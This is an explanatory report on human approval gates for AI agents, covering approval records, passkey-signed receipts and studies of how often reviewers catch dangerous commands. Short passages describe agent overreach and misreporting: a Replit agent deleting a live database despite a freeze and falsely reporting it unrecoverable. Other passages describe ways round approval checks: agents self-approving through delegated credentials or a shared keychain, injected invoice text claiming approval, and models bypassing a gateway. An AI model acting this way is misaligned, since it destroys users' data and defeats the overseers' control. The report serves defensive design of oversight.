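# Human approval of AI actions: when a sign-off counts as evidence

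## What an approval gate is and what its record must prove

An approval gate is a point where a system must wait for a person's approval before carrying out an action. Companies have long used such gates for large payments, requiring a second employee to sign before the money leaves. Gates now also apply to AI agents, which are programs in which a language model decides on the next step and other software carries it out. Agents now hold credentials that let them release payments, delete data or write to customers. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) examined 21 production systems as of April 2026 and found that 15 let users approve or reject individual operations while the agent works.

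When the person answers, the system usually records the answer. The relying party is whoever may later have to decide whether to trust that record. It may be an auditor, a business partner, a court, or a machine, such as a payment system that has to release or refuse the money within seconds.

### How an agent acts, and where the gate stands

A language model on its own only produces text. To let it do more, a developer gives it a list of tools, each with a name and the parameters it takes. To use a tool, the model writes a structured request that names the tool and gives values for its parameters. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, from the Claude documentation, explains that the model "never runs anything on its own". Other software runs the operation and returns the result, which the model uses to choose its next step. An agent repeats this loop until the task is done.

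An approval gate stands between the request and the operation. Tools that a developer defines run in the developer's application, according to Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude*, so the application can hold a request, ask a person to approve it, and then run it or drop it. But Anthropic runs some tools, such as web search, on its own servers and returns the results in the same response, so the developer's application has no request to hold.

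An approval gate exists only where somebody has built one. People who use coding agents see permission prompts all day and may assume that any agent will pause before doing something risky. *Authorization you build*, a set of lecture slides from UT Austin, lists this as a common misunderstanding, because the prompts guard the coding tool, and a program that runs unattended at night won't pause for approval unless its author wrote an approval step. A gate also does little good if the agent can reach the same credentials by another route.

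Few designers would require approval for every action. The Amazon Web Services guidance *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* warns that sending every action to a person produces rubber-stamp approvals. It proposes letting read-only operations run without approval, requiring one reviewer for low-risk changes, and applying stricter checks to payments, deletions and messages to outsiders. Fixed rules should decide which level of review an action needs, because text that makes a dangerous request look harmless could fool a language model that has read the same untrusted material as the agent.

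Approval takes several forms. In the simplest, the agent describes in the chat what it is about to do, and the user types an answer. A user who says yes has approved the agent's description, which may not match the request that follows. A popup can be more accurate because the application can fill it in from the request. In one pattern AWS describes, the agent pauses and passes the function's name and parameter values to the application, which shows them to the user with yes and no options.

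Other approvals come from someone who is not sitting in front of the agent. The workflow stops, and the reviewer gets an email or a card in an approval app, perhaps on a phone. If no answer arrives in time, the safe default is to block the action. In the version that AWS documents for its Step Functions service, the paused workflow issues a token, the reviewer decides in the app, and the app sends the token back with the decision, using credentials that the app holds. This matters for the record because the workflow receives only the app's report that a reviewer approved the action, with no direct confirmation from the reviewer.

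A person can also approve a whole plan in advance. This saves interruptions, but the details of later steps may not exist yet. The UT Austin slides give the example of an agent with full credentials and the goal "fix grades and notify everyone", which discovers the targets, values and recipients only as it works. A standing grant, such as "don't ask again", is broader still because it covers future actions of the same kind. AWS accepts such grants for routine work if each one is revocable and covers a specific command or resource. A grant with no limits on the parameters removes human oversight from a whole class of operations.

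### A transfer of 2,400,000 dollars

In *Authorization Receipts for High-Risk Agent Actions*, Schrock (2026) follows an invented payment through such a gate. At 17:21:04 UTC on 9 June 2026, an AI agent called agent-recon-7 proposes a wire transfer of 2,400,000 US dollars. Under the company's policy for wires over 100,000 dollars, this one needs two approvals. At 17:21:05 the system sends a request to the approver jchen-controller, who has fifteen minutes to answer and signs at 17:24:40. At 17:25:02, having received the required approvals, the system marks the authorization as used so that nobody can present it to that system again.

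Iman Schrock works at EMILIA Protocol, a company that markets approval technology. The document is an Internet-Draft, a working paper posted with the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards. Anyone can write and post one without endorsement, and such documents "have no formal status", according to the IETF's *Internet-Drafts* page. The newest revision, number 12, is dated 16 August 2026 and will lapse in February 2027 unless another replaces it. Its header gives "Standards Track" as the intended status, but the IETF's tracker listed revision 11, a week older, as an individual's draft in none of the organization's publication streams. EMILIA Protocol nonetheless calls its protocol "an open standard" on its web page *Trust, enforced at the action level*. The draft is one company's work in progress, but it is a good guide to the problem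 because Schrock works the example through field by field and spends many pages on what the resulting record fails to prove.

### What the log line leaves open

Suppose the company had no such protocol and kept only an ordinary log with the line "approved by jchen, 17:24". This is close to what Schrock describes as the usual arrangement, in which a click in a workflow tool is recorded in a database that the approval system's operator can alter.

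Suppose the money went to a fraudster. Jordan Chen, the person behind the identifier, remembers approving a payment of 240,000 dollars to a supplier the company has used for years. The log line can't show whether Chen is right, because it records no amount, payee or date. It would look the same whether everything had gone as it should, a colleague had clicked on Chen's unlocked computer, or an administrator had added the entry the next morning to tidy up the file. It also doesn't show whether anyone gave the second approval that the policy required.

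AWS recommends a fuller log that records the reviewer's identity, the times of the notification and the response, the operation under review, the decision and any escalation. It also advises storing what the reviewer needs for the decision, including the agent's reasoning and the likely consequences, before sending the notification. With such a log, the company could at least check whether the request said 240,000 or 2,400,000. But the bank would still have to trust that nobody had edited the company's own log afterward.

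Several different things are in dispute here, and it helps to pull them apart. A record of an approval may support any of five claims:

1. This person approved. The log line names an account, and more people than its owner may be able to act through an account.
2. They approved this payload. The payload is the exact action awaiting approval, with all its parameters; for the transfer, these include the amount, the currency and the receiving account. Chen may have approved a different transfer, or someone may have swapped the account number after the click.
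3. This is what the screen showed them. The payload may have contained the fraudster's account while the card on Chen's phone displayed the name of the old supplier.
4. The system then executed this and nothing else. An approval comes before the action, so the payment may still have failed, gone out twice, or gone out with other details.
5. They examined it. Chen may have tapped "approve" in a lift, between two other messages.

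Proving one of these claims does little to prove the others. Chen may have read every line carefully on a screen that displayed the wrong payee. Or the screen may have been accurate and the signature genuine, but Chen may not have looked at the amount or the payee's name. A relying party that checks only whether there was an approval will find one in both cases.

### Digests, signatures and passkeys

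Three pieces of cryptography recur in any attempt to do better than the log line.

A digest is a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from data. Schrock's draft uses SHA-256, which always produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 letters and digits, however large the input. Changing one digit of a payment's amount produces a completely different digest, and nobody knows a practical way to find two payloads with the same digest. A digest can therefore stand in for the whole payload. But software can write the same payment in many ways, such as with the fields in another order or with extra spaces, and each version would have its own digest. Everyone involved therefore has to agree on one way of writing the payment, called the canonical form, and calculate the digest from that.

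A digest alone can't show who approved an action, because anyone can calculate one. An administrator who changed the amount in the database could calculate a new digest to make the entry look consistent. A digital signature solves this problem by using two matching keys: a private key, which the signer keeps secret, and a public key, which anyone may have. Only the private key can produce the signature, and anyone with the public key can check it.

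In the draft, the system first calculates the digest of the payload. It puts this digest into a small file along with the approver's identifier, the policy that applies, the expiry time and a random number that it never reuses. It then calculates the digest of that file, and the approver signs this second digest. If somebody later changes 2,400,000 to 2,500,000, the payload no longer matches the digest in the file. If they update the file to match, the signature no longer matches the file. To produce a valid signature, they would need Chen's private key.

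Many systems protect their logs with something that looks similar, a message authentication code (commonly HMAC), which uses one shared secret key both to make the code and to check it. This is adequate when a company wants to know whether an outsider has tampered with its files, but close to useless in a dispute between the company and its bank. The bank needs the key to check the code, and anyone with the key can produce a valid code for any entry. The company could therefore have faked an entry, and so could the bank once it has the key. For this reason, Schrock bars shared secrets from every step that an outsider has to verify.

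A signature has a similar problem if the wrong party holds the private key. Some approval systems keep a key for each user and sign on the user's behalf after a login. The signature then gives the relying party only a more durable record of the operator's claim that the user approved. With a passkey, the approver holds the private key instead. A passkey is a key pair that a phone, laptop or small plug-in security key creates and uses through a web standard called WebAuthn. In an ordinary login, the website sends a random number, and the device signs it only after checking a fingerprint, face or PIN, a step called user verification. Schrock's recommended design replaces the random number with the digest of the approval file, so Chen uses the same gesture to sign this particular transfer instead of logging in. The device's response also records that user verification took place.

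Whoever holds the receipt can show which transfer the key signed, down to the cent. The receipt is weaker evidence for the other claims, and later versions of the draft state them more carefully. The first version, from June 2026, promised to bind "a named, accountable human approver" to the action, while revision 12 refers to "an enrolled approver key". The new wording is more accurate because a signature comes from a key, and the link between that key and Jordan Chen depends on the company's key directory. Schrock also says that the basic receipt cannot show what appeared on the screen, and that it doesn't prove that Chen understood the transfer or that the money moved. The entry at 17:25:02 records that the approval was used up, but confirming that a payment followed requires checking the bank's records.

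### Preventing and recording

An approval gate should stop bad actions and leave evidence of who approved the others. A gate that does one of these may not do the other.

A coding agent may ask for approval before it deletes a folder. If the developer sees that it is the wrong folder and clicks no, the gate has served its purpose, even if no record of the click remains after the window closes. The reverse can happen with payments. Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) reports that Google's Agent Payments Protocol creates records that can show, if a transaction is disputed, what information each participant received. According to the article, these records don't help when an agent buys something its user did not approve. The buyer has better evidence for a complaint but has still lost the money, at least for now.

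Schrock sorts deployments by how much they can prevent. In the strongest group, the system that moves the money checks the approval itself and refuses to pay without it, so only someone who controls that system can bypass the gate. In the middle group, a separate layer sits between the agent and the credential. That layer protects well against the agent's errors and against prompt injection (hostile instructions hidden in material the agent reads), but an operator who controls the code can switch it off. In the weakest group, the actions run regardless and the receipts are for auditors. A receipt's signature can be equally sound in all three groups, so a relying party that checks only the signature cannot tell whether the gate could have stopped anything. The draft requires each receipt to declare its group, though Schrock notes that the company's reference software does not yet do this.

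Even the strongest arrangement cannot prevent a fraud that the approver approves. If Chen had signed for the fraudster's account with a valid passkey, there would be excellent evidence of the approval, but the 2,400,000 dollars would still be lost. Schrock calls a receipt "evidence, not authorization", meaning that the system that pays should still apply its own current rules and may reject a transfer that has every required signature.

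A July 2025 incident shows what can happen without an approval gate or an independent record. An agent on the software platform Replit ran a destructive command on a live database after its user had repeatedly told it to freeze all changes, erasing records of about 1,200 executives and as many companies. According to the UT Austin slides, the freeze existed only as words in the conversation, one credential gave access to both the test and live systems, and no human saw the exact command before it ran. Wang and colleagues likewise trace the loss to settings that gave the agent write access to live data during a development task. The only record was the agent's own account, in which it reported that the data could not be restored, but the restore worked.

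The two jobs do support each other in one way. If a policy requires a signed approval for every large transfer, a large transfer without one is evidence that somebody bypassed the control. Under the draft, approvers also sign their refusals, so a payment made after a signed refusal would be equally strong evidence of a bypass. Neither inference is reliable with an ordinary log, because anyone who can add an entry can also remove one.

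## How people respond to repeated approval prompts

Jordan Chen's signature on a bank transfer is evidence of the transfer's quality only if Chen would probably have refused a bad one. A reviewer who approves everything leaves the same records as one who reads every line, until a bad request comes along. Telling them apart requires both the catch rate, which is the share of bad actions a reviewer refuses, and the false-alarm rate, which is the share of good actions the reviewer refuses.

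Most of the evidence on approval rates comes from coding agents. Wang and colleagues point out that a single request to reorganize a program's login code can trigger dozens of approval prompts, one for each file change, command or call to another service. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of permission prompts, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%.

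Neither figure shows that people review badly. Most commands that a coding agent proposes are routine, and if 3 in every 100 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 97%. To measure how often people catch dangerous commands, researchers have to show them commands known to be dangerous and count the refusals.

### One dangerous command in a working session

Anthropic tested how people respond to a dangerous permission prompt with 1,053 paid testers, hired through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers worked in a purpose-built environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behavior. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded the tester's answer. Only the displayed text changed, so nothing dangerous ran if the tester approved.

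Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused. Anthropic also put the same commands through auto mode, in which a second AI model, the classifier, sorts commands into safe and harmful and decides whether each one may run. The classifier blocked 937 of them, or 89%. It blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers refused only 6 that the classifier let through. Both caught 137 and both missed 110. Adding the testers' refusals to the classifier's would have raised the total caught from 937 to 943.

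The testers' catch rate also fell with the number of prompts they had already answered. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's catch rate stayed flat. Anthropic does not report whether the swap was randomly timed. If it wasn't, the testers who had already answered 50 prompts may have been fast clickers from the start, and part of the drop would reflect differences between testers rather than the effect of repeated prompts. Even early in a session, testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands.

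With 1,053 answers, sampling error is only about two percentage points either way. The larger doubts are about the setting and who ran the study. Anthropic makes the classifier and published the result when announcing that the classifier would become the default. The software developer Simon Willison (2026), in a blog post also called *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepted that asking people to click OK every few steps won't make them safe. But he noted that the classifier still missed 11% of the commands, and he wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate claims about prompt injection.

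The testers were not working on their own code. A tester who suspected that the computer was a disposable copy might reasonably let a deletion run, while a developer at work knows which folder holds the only version of something. Catch rates in real work could therefore be higher. They could also be lower, because the testers knew they were being evaluated and may have been more careful than usual.

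Anthropic also gives no false-alarm rate for the testers. Without one, a catch rate is hard to interpret, since a reviewer who refused every command would score 100%. Anthropic's earlier post does give a false-alarm rate for the classifier, which blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls by the company's own staff. The classifier also missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions. The post calls switching to the classifier "arguably a regression" for people who already check every action carefully. The August comparison is therefore with typical reviewers and doesn't show how a careful one would have done.

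Anthropic also had a model grade the harm done in sessions of real work from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. The difference is in the same direction as in the experiment, but users chose their own mode, and the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

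### Where the figure of one third comes from

Another figure from 2026 is much more favorable to human reviewers, with the average player of a browser game missing about one in three dangerous commands. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* reports on more than 40,000 runs and 409,000 decisions, in which players approved or denied an agent's commands against the clock.

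The count accurately describes the game, but the game differs from work, as its author acknowledges. About 34% of the commands were threats, and players knew their job was to catch them. A run lasted about ten decisions on average, which left little time to get bored. Anthropic's testers, by contrast, saw one dangerous command in a whole session, without warning and while they were busy with something else.

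The game's results suggest that the testers were able to recognize danger. Players missed only 11.7% of the obviously destructive commands, such as one that erases the entire disk, whereas the testers approved 86.4% of commands that Anthropic calls clearly dangerous. The comparison is rough because the people and the commands were different, but the gap is very wide. Most people seem able to spot such a command when they are looking for one, but they mostly aren't looking when they are in the middle of other work.

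Watching closely for threats also led players to block safe commands. They blocked a harmless command that clears out old build files 45% of the time, and one that points to a company's internal package server 59% of the time. While 35.2% of players caught every threat, only 20.8% did so without blocking more than a fifth of the safe commands. At work, each false alarm would hold up a task, and a developer who raised them all day would soon be under pressure to stop. The two figures are compatible because alert people miss roughly a third of threats over a few minutes, while the 86% Anthropic found applies when the danger was rare and unannounced.

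### Habituation

People stop looking at approval prompts partly because of habituation, which means they pay less attention to a prompt as it is repeated. Researchers studied this in browser and phone warnings well before coding agents were common. The usual explanation is that the brain forms a model of something when it first sees it, then compares later sightings with that model. When they match, the brain suppresses its response and relies on the model. This is automatic, so a person can intend to read every warning and still not do it.

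Habituation to warnings sets in quickly. In a brain-scanning study, *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues found that activity in visual processing areas dropped sharply at the second exposure to a warning and fell further after that.

*Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) measured habituation over five consecutive days. Each day, 15 people lay in a scanner and rated the severity of warnings, many of them shown four times a day, while a camera tracked their eyes. On average, their eyes rested on 9.1 points per viewing on the first day and 7.35 on the fifth. Attention recovered somewhat overnight, but not enough to make up for the decline. The researchers also showed images of ordinary software, some of them new each day, to separate habituation from tiredness.

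To test whether people who look less at warnings also make worse decisions, which a scanner can't show, the same team ran a three-week field experiment with 102 students. Every weekday, the students installed and ranked three phone apps from an app store that the researchers secretly controlled. Before each download, a warning listed the permissions the app requested. The researchers told the students to reject any app that asked for one of four permissions, such as deleting their photos or charging purchases to their credit card. The students had passed a quiz on these four permissions, and the researchers had warned them that they might lose course credit if they reviewed too many apps that asked for them.

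Among students whose warnings always looked the same, the share of risky apps rejected fell from 87% to 55% over the three weeks. It fell more slowly when the warning's appearance kept changing. The students knew they were supposed to reject these apps, and afterward they still rated their concern about the four permissions at an average of 6.03 out of 7.

These students saw only about five warnings per weekday, so habituation is not limited to people who answer hundreds of prompts. Somebody who approves payments has a workload much closer to theirs than to that of a coding session. However, more than a third of the warnings contained a forbidden permission. Bad payments are presumably much rarer, so an approver gets even less practice at refusing.

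An older experiment resembles Anthropic's more closely. In 2013, Bravo-Lillo and colleagues showed people the same dialog in quick succession and then changed its contents, as Vance and colleagues describe in their review of earlier work. Only 14% noticed at once. The match with Anthropic's 13.6% is a coincidence, but in both cases people were answering a familiar dialog whose contents had changed. In a 2014 follow-up, showing the dialog more often cut the share who noticed to about a third.

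Habituation probably explains some of the fall from 17% to 5% among Anthropic's testers, but tiredness or growing trust would produce the same curve. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study by Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues of how people oversee agents, quotes one of the 12 regular AI users interviewed: "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless". *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview study of software practitioners, likewise found that people step back as their confidence in an agent increases. Stepping back can be a sensible use of limited attention, but it also means that approvers are least prepared for a bad action when it follows a long run of good ones.

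Asking for approval of more actions could make a system less safe if the reviewer's attention declines. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulated this with 125 agent actions and a reviewer who catches everything for the first 25 reviews and then becomes steadily less reliable. When the reviewer saw every action, 57% of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 42% when the reviewer saw only the riskiest 64% of actions. Turan states that this result follows from the assumed fatigue and is not a finding about real people. Judging by Anthropic's testers, the simulation also greatly overestimates how much a fresh reviewer catches. If a person catches only 17% at the start, showing them fewer prompts will preserve little protection.

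Some evidence suggests that showing people fewer prompts does not by itself make them read each one more closely. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. The assistant proposed 18 actions, of which 11 were necessary for the tasks and 7 went beyond them, such as reading the user's bank transactions. One group had to answer a prompt for every action. Another group first set rules for four kinds of action and then saw 10.9 prompts on average. When prompted about an action beyond the tasks, the second group approved it 66.8% of the time, compared with 40.3% in the first group. Yan warns against reading this as cause and effect, because each person's rules determined which prompts appeared.

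### When people stop answering at all

Many users switch the prompts off. According to Anthropic, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written at least one standing permission for shell commands, and the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Most of these permissions are very broad. Anthropic counts 5% that allow any command and another 43% that allow any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly as broad because such a program can do whatever a command can. About 62% of users had at some point either bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions now start with the checks bypassed.

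A command that runs under one of these grants has no individual approval to examine. The user's last decision may be weeks old and may have concerned a different command. A log that marks both these commands and individually approved ones as "approved" therefore mixes weak evidence with no evidence.

People who say they review code carefully also approve actions without checking them closely. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents and found that 64% often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure was 61% among those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, not reliably lower than the 67% among the rest. Of the developers who had heard of security or privacy problems with agents, 70% often approved without close review, compared with 43% of those who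 had not. This difference remained after the researchers accounted for how often and how long people had used agents.

These are self-reports from volunteers, and they don't measure how many of the unread requests were harmful. They still give a relying party reason not to assume that a generally diligent approver took care over a particular approval.

Some of this behavior can be read more favorably. Wu and colleagues cite records of millions of Claude Code sessions, in which experienced users turned on automatic approval more often but also interrupted the agent more often. In their own survey of developers, 57% said they watch the agent's output and step in when needed. People who work this way may supervise quite well by watching the work instead of answering prompts. The approval record will miss most of that supervision, and only 20% of the developers said they logged or audited what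 their agents did.

In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 290 public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, of coding agents that damaged or leaked files, or were open to such misuse. Of these, 158 described confirmed harm, 49 described a demonstrated attack, and 83 described flaws with no demonstrated impact. Where the outcome was known, 40% of the harm could not be fully reversed.

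The researchers found that the user's role in reviewing actions was a factor in 105 of the 290 reports. In 80 of these, actions ran under automatic approval, often in what users call "YOLO mode". In 31, the user got a prompt with too little information about what the command would do. (Some reports belong to both groups.) One user turned off deletion protection so the agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

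Failures of the surrounding software (218 reports) and mistakes by the model (168) were more common. This fits the idea that the approver is one of several safeguards and is often absent. The reports don't show how often approvers catch bad actions, because people post when an agent wipes a drive but seldom when they read a prompt and click no. The collection therefore contains almost none of the cases in which review worked.

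### What one approval tells a relying party

The two rates can now show how much a single approval should change anyone's mind. The tool for this is the likelihood ratio, which compares how often an approval occurs when the action is safe with how often it occurs when the action is dangerous:

likelihood ratio of an approval = P(approve, given safe) ÷ P(approve, given dangerous)

The strength of an approval as evidence of safety depends on the approval rate for safe actions divided by the rate for dangerous ones. A ratio of 1 means that an approval carries no information, and a higher ratio means stronger evidence of safety. Anthropic's testers approved 86.4% of the dangerous commands. The nearest available figure for safe commands is the 97% of all prompts that ordinary users approve, which must be close to the rate for safe prompts if nearly all prompts are safe. The ratio is then 0.97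 ÷ 0.864, or about 1.12.

Suppose that 1% of an agent's proposed commands are dangerous. Out of 100,000 prompts, these rates would give the following:

| | Dangerous | Safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 864 | 96,030 | 96,894 |
| Refused | 136 | 2,970 | 3,106 |
| Total | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |

Before anyone answers the prompt, a given command has a 1% chance of being dangerous. Among approved commands, 864 out of 96,894 are dangerous, or about 0.89%, so approval reduces the risk by roughly a ninth. If the approver has already answered 50 prompts and catches only 5% of dangerous commands, the chance falls only to 0.98%.

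A refusal is much stronger evidence than an approval. People refuse 13.6% of dangerous commands and 3% of safe ones, a likelihood ratio of about 4.5. Only about 4.4% of refused commands are dangerous, but a refused command is still worth a second look. A system that lets an agent keep asking until somebody clicks yes discards that evidence.

This calculation is weakened by using rates from two different populations. The 97% describes ordinary users doing their own work, and the 86.4% describes paid testers in an artificial setting. Nobody measured how often those testers approved safe commands, but this matters little for approvals. Even if they had approved every safe command, the ratio would be only 1 ÷ 0.864, or about 1.16. Their approval would still be weak evidence of safety, lowering the 1% risk only to 0.87%.

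The figure for refusals is much less certain. It would drop from 4.5 to 1.9 with Anthropic's earlier approval rate of 93%, and rise to 13.6 if the testers had approved 99% of the safe commands. One can say with some confidence only that a refusal is stronger evidence than an approval.

Yan's experiment avoids the mismatch because it measured both rates in the same people. The 34 participants who answered a prompt for every action approved 94.1% of the necessary actions and 40.3% of those that went beyond the task. Their approval was therefore some evidence that an action stayed within the task, with a likelihood ratio of about 2.3, which would cut a 1% risk that the action went beyond it to 0.43%.

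But the conditions made it easier to pay attention, because more than a third of the actions were out of bounds and sessions took only about 11 minutes, including the questionnaires. An action can also go beyond the task without being dangerous. In that group, 88% approved an unrequested phone call to the airport to confirm a flight, which many people would welcome, while 35% let the assistant read private messages.

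None of these ratios can be applied directly to Chen, who approves payments under a company policy and might refuse most bad ones. But they do show that the likelihood ratio for Chen's approval depends on how often Chen would sign a fraudulent transfer, which is missing from Chen's record. A passkey signature can make it nearly certain that Chen's key approved this transfer, but it doesn't change that ratio.

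### Why rejected plans prove less than they seem to

Claude Code also asks users to approve whole plans. According to Anthropic, users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual permission requests. The company takes this as a sign that people scrutinize plans more, which may well be true. The difference at least shows that users don't click yes on every dialog.

A rejection rate still can't show whether people reject the right plans. Suppose 300 of 1,000 plans have a serious flaw. One reviewer rejects 270 of the flawed plans and 120 of the good ones. Another barely reads them and rejects 117 of the flawed plans and 273 of the good ones. Both reject 390 plans, or 39%. Of the 610 plans the first reviewer approves, 30 are flawed, or about 5%. Of the 610 the second approves, 183 are flawed, or 30%, the same share as before review. To tell these reviewers apart, we would need to know which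 plans were flawed, and Anthropic's usage data doesn't include that.

Users may also reject plans for reasons that have little to do with danger. A plan involves many choices, so there is more to dislike, and rejecting it is an easy way to give the agent further instructions. When Wu and colleagues asked developers why they step in while an agent is working, 65% said it had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, 54% said it had chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach, and only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command. If people reject plans for similar reasons, a high rejection rate shows that they have read enough to know what they want, which responses to most permission prompts don't show. But they could still overlook a step that deletes a database.

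Dissanayake and colleagues had 36 people do programming tasks with an agent whose code was sometimes correct, sometimes failed visibly, and sometimes contained a defect that the automatic checks didn't catch. Participants readily identified the visible failures, but they often missed the silent defects while feeling highly confident. Many had run their own checks, but these were too general to reveal the problem, or the participants misread the results.

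## Proving who approved

A catch rate applies to a particular reviewer, so a relying party needs to know who gave an approval to judge how much weight it deserves. The log line "approved by jchen, 17:24" identifies an account. Attributing the approval to Jordan Chen requires a chain of inferences from the click to a login session, from the session to an account, and from the account to the credential that opened it. If the approval is signed, the chain continues through a device and an enrolled key to a named person. Each of these inferences can be wrong even if the others are right.

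### From a click to a credential

The server that collects an approval receives only a web request, and a script or an agent that operates the browser can send the same request as Chen's click. NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, uses the term "authentication intent" for a required action, such as pressing a button, that stops malware on a device from logging in without the owner's knowledge. An on-screen button is a poor safeguard because software that controls the screen can press it, whereas the button on a plug-in security key has to be pressed by hand.

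Servers recognize a session by a token that the browser sends with every request. The token shows that somebody logged in earlier, and it works for whoever is now at the keyboard. A colleague who finds Chen's laptop unlocked can approve the transfer, and so can a thief who has copied the token to another machine. Asking for a fresh login at the moment of approval prevents most of these false approvals.

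Several people may use one account. W3C's passkey standard, *Web Authentication* (2026), explicitly allows for this. In many systems, an administrator can also reset a user's password or open a session as that user to fix a problem. If the log records only the account, the administrator's approval looks like the user's.

Agents make the account even less reliable as evidence of who approved an action. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (Errico, 2026) distinguishes the human an agent acts for, the service account it uses and the agent session. In Errico's example, a user asks an assistant to email a sales report, and each tool runs with credentials delegated from the user. The mail server may log the user's name for a message that the agent wrote and sent. If an approval system accepts such credentials, the agent can approve its own proposal, and the log will list Chen as the approver.

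The credential is the next weak point. NIST defines authentication as proving control of the authenticators bound to an account, such as a password or a phone, so anyone else who controls them also passes. With some methods, an attacker doesn't even need the phone. NIST's *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements* no longer allow logins in which the user compares a code on the phone with one on the computer and taps "approve". Attackers had been sending repeated requests, and some people approved one just to stop the interruptions. The user must now transfer the code between devices, for instance by typing it in. NIST also bars email as the second channel for a login.

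These rules don't cover approvals of payments, but an approval card that needs only a tap has the same weakness. A link in an email proves only that someone with access to the mailbox followed it.

### When the agent can write to the approval channel

An agent with access to the mailbox could follow the link itself. The same problem arises wherever an approval reaches the gate through something the agent can change, such as a chat it posts in, a database row it can edit or a setting in its own process. An outsider could also hide text in an invoice stating that the controller has already approved the payment, and a language model that reads the invoice may treat the statement as true.

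Models differ greatly in how well they resist such manipulation. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) tested 15 language models on eight attack scenarios based on documented agent incidents. The models that completed the full test refused between 38% and 100% of the attacks. A gate therefore shouldn't rely on the model to decide whether an approval is genuine.

Kodathala's alternative is a gateway on a separate machine that the agent has no credentials for. Every message from a user carries a code that the user's software computes with a secret key, and the gateway allows an action only within a limited time after a verified message. The gateway blocked all nine documented incidents within its scope. A comparison system that checked the details of each action but not the user's identity blocked four of them. Kodathala designed both systems, so the exact difference deserves some caution.

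The gateway has no effect on actions that bypass it. In tests with two agent programs, the model bypassed it by using the built-in tools whenever they were still switched on. Verifying the user also doesn't stop a hidden instruction from misusing that user's permissions. Because the codes are HMACs, the gateway could have produced any of them itself, so they prove little to an outsider.

### What a passkey signs

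When Chen approves the transfer with a passkey, the steps are as follows:

1. The approval system sends Chen's browser a challenge, which in Schrock's design is the digest of the approval file.
2. The browser writes a short text called the client data. It contains the challenge, the address of the website requesting the signature and the type of operation. The browser sends a digest of this text to the device.
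3. The device checks Chen's fingerprint, face or PIN.
4. The device assembles its own data, normally 37 bytes: a 32-byte digest of the website's domain, one byte of yes-or-no flags and a four-byte counter.
5. The device signs its own data together with the digest of the client data.

The result, called an assertion, consists of the client data, the device's data and the signature. A relying party verifies the signature with the public key on file for Chen and confirms that the challenge matches the approval file. It also checks the website's address, so a signature collected by a lookalike site would fail. The counter should rise with each signature. If it doesn't, someone may have copied the key. W3C treats this only as a warning sign, and some devices always leave the counter at zero.

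In a passkey response, one flag shows that somebody touched the device, and another shows that user verification succeeded. An approval needs the second flag, but developers have to require user verification explicitly. By default, the standard only prefers it, so a device that can't check a fingerprint or PIN may still sign. Schrock's draft requires verifiers to reject a passkey approval without the user verification flag.

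The device checks the fingerprint itself and reports only that the check succeeded. The assertion contains no fingerprint and no proof of a name. W3C notes that user verification gives a website no "concrete identification of the user". Repeated use of a key indicates the same user each time, but W3C counts everyone who shares a device as one user. A partner whose fingerprint is stored on Chen's phone, or an assistant who knows the PIN, can produce an assertion with the same flags as Chen's.

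The flag is also only as trustworthy as the device that set it. The standard permits software-only passkeys, so someone could write a program that sets the flag without checking anyone. Attestation guards against this. When a user registers a key, the device can supply a signed statement of its make and model, which the relying party can trace to the manufacturer. Schrock recommends collecting this statement but doesn't require it, and without it the relying party has to trust the flag without knowing what kind of device set it.

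### Who holds the private key

Schrock's draft sorts approval keys into three classes according to who has custody of them:

| Class | Where the key is | Who else might sign | What a valid signature shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, device-bound | In the approver's phone, laptop or security key | Anyone who can unlock the device | The enrolled device signed after a user check |
| B, software | In an app or keychain on the approver's equipment | Any person or program able to use the key | Software with access to the enrolled key signed |
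| C, operator-held | With the company that runs the approval system | The operator, or an intruder in its systems | The operator's system signed in the approver's name |

The draft recommends Class A and accepts Class B where passkeys are impractical. Class B is risky with agents because a coding agent running on Chen's computer under Chen's login may be able to use the same keychain as Chen's other programs. The agent could then initiate an action and sign the approval as Chen.

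W3C distinguishes passkeys that stay on one device from those that can be copied to others, for example through a cloud account. Copying helps a person who loses a phone, but an intruder in the cloud account may be able to obtain the key. Every assertion includes a flag showing whether the key can be backed up, a property fixed when the device creates the key. Schrock's verification steps don't mention the flag, so a relying party that insists on a device-bound key has to check it separately. For the highest level of login security, NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Fenton and colleagues, July 2025) require a key that nobody can export.

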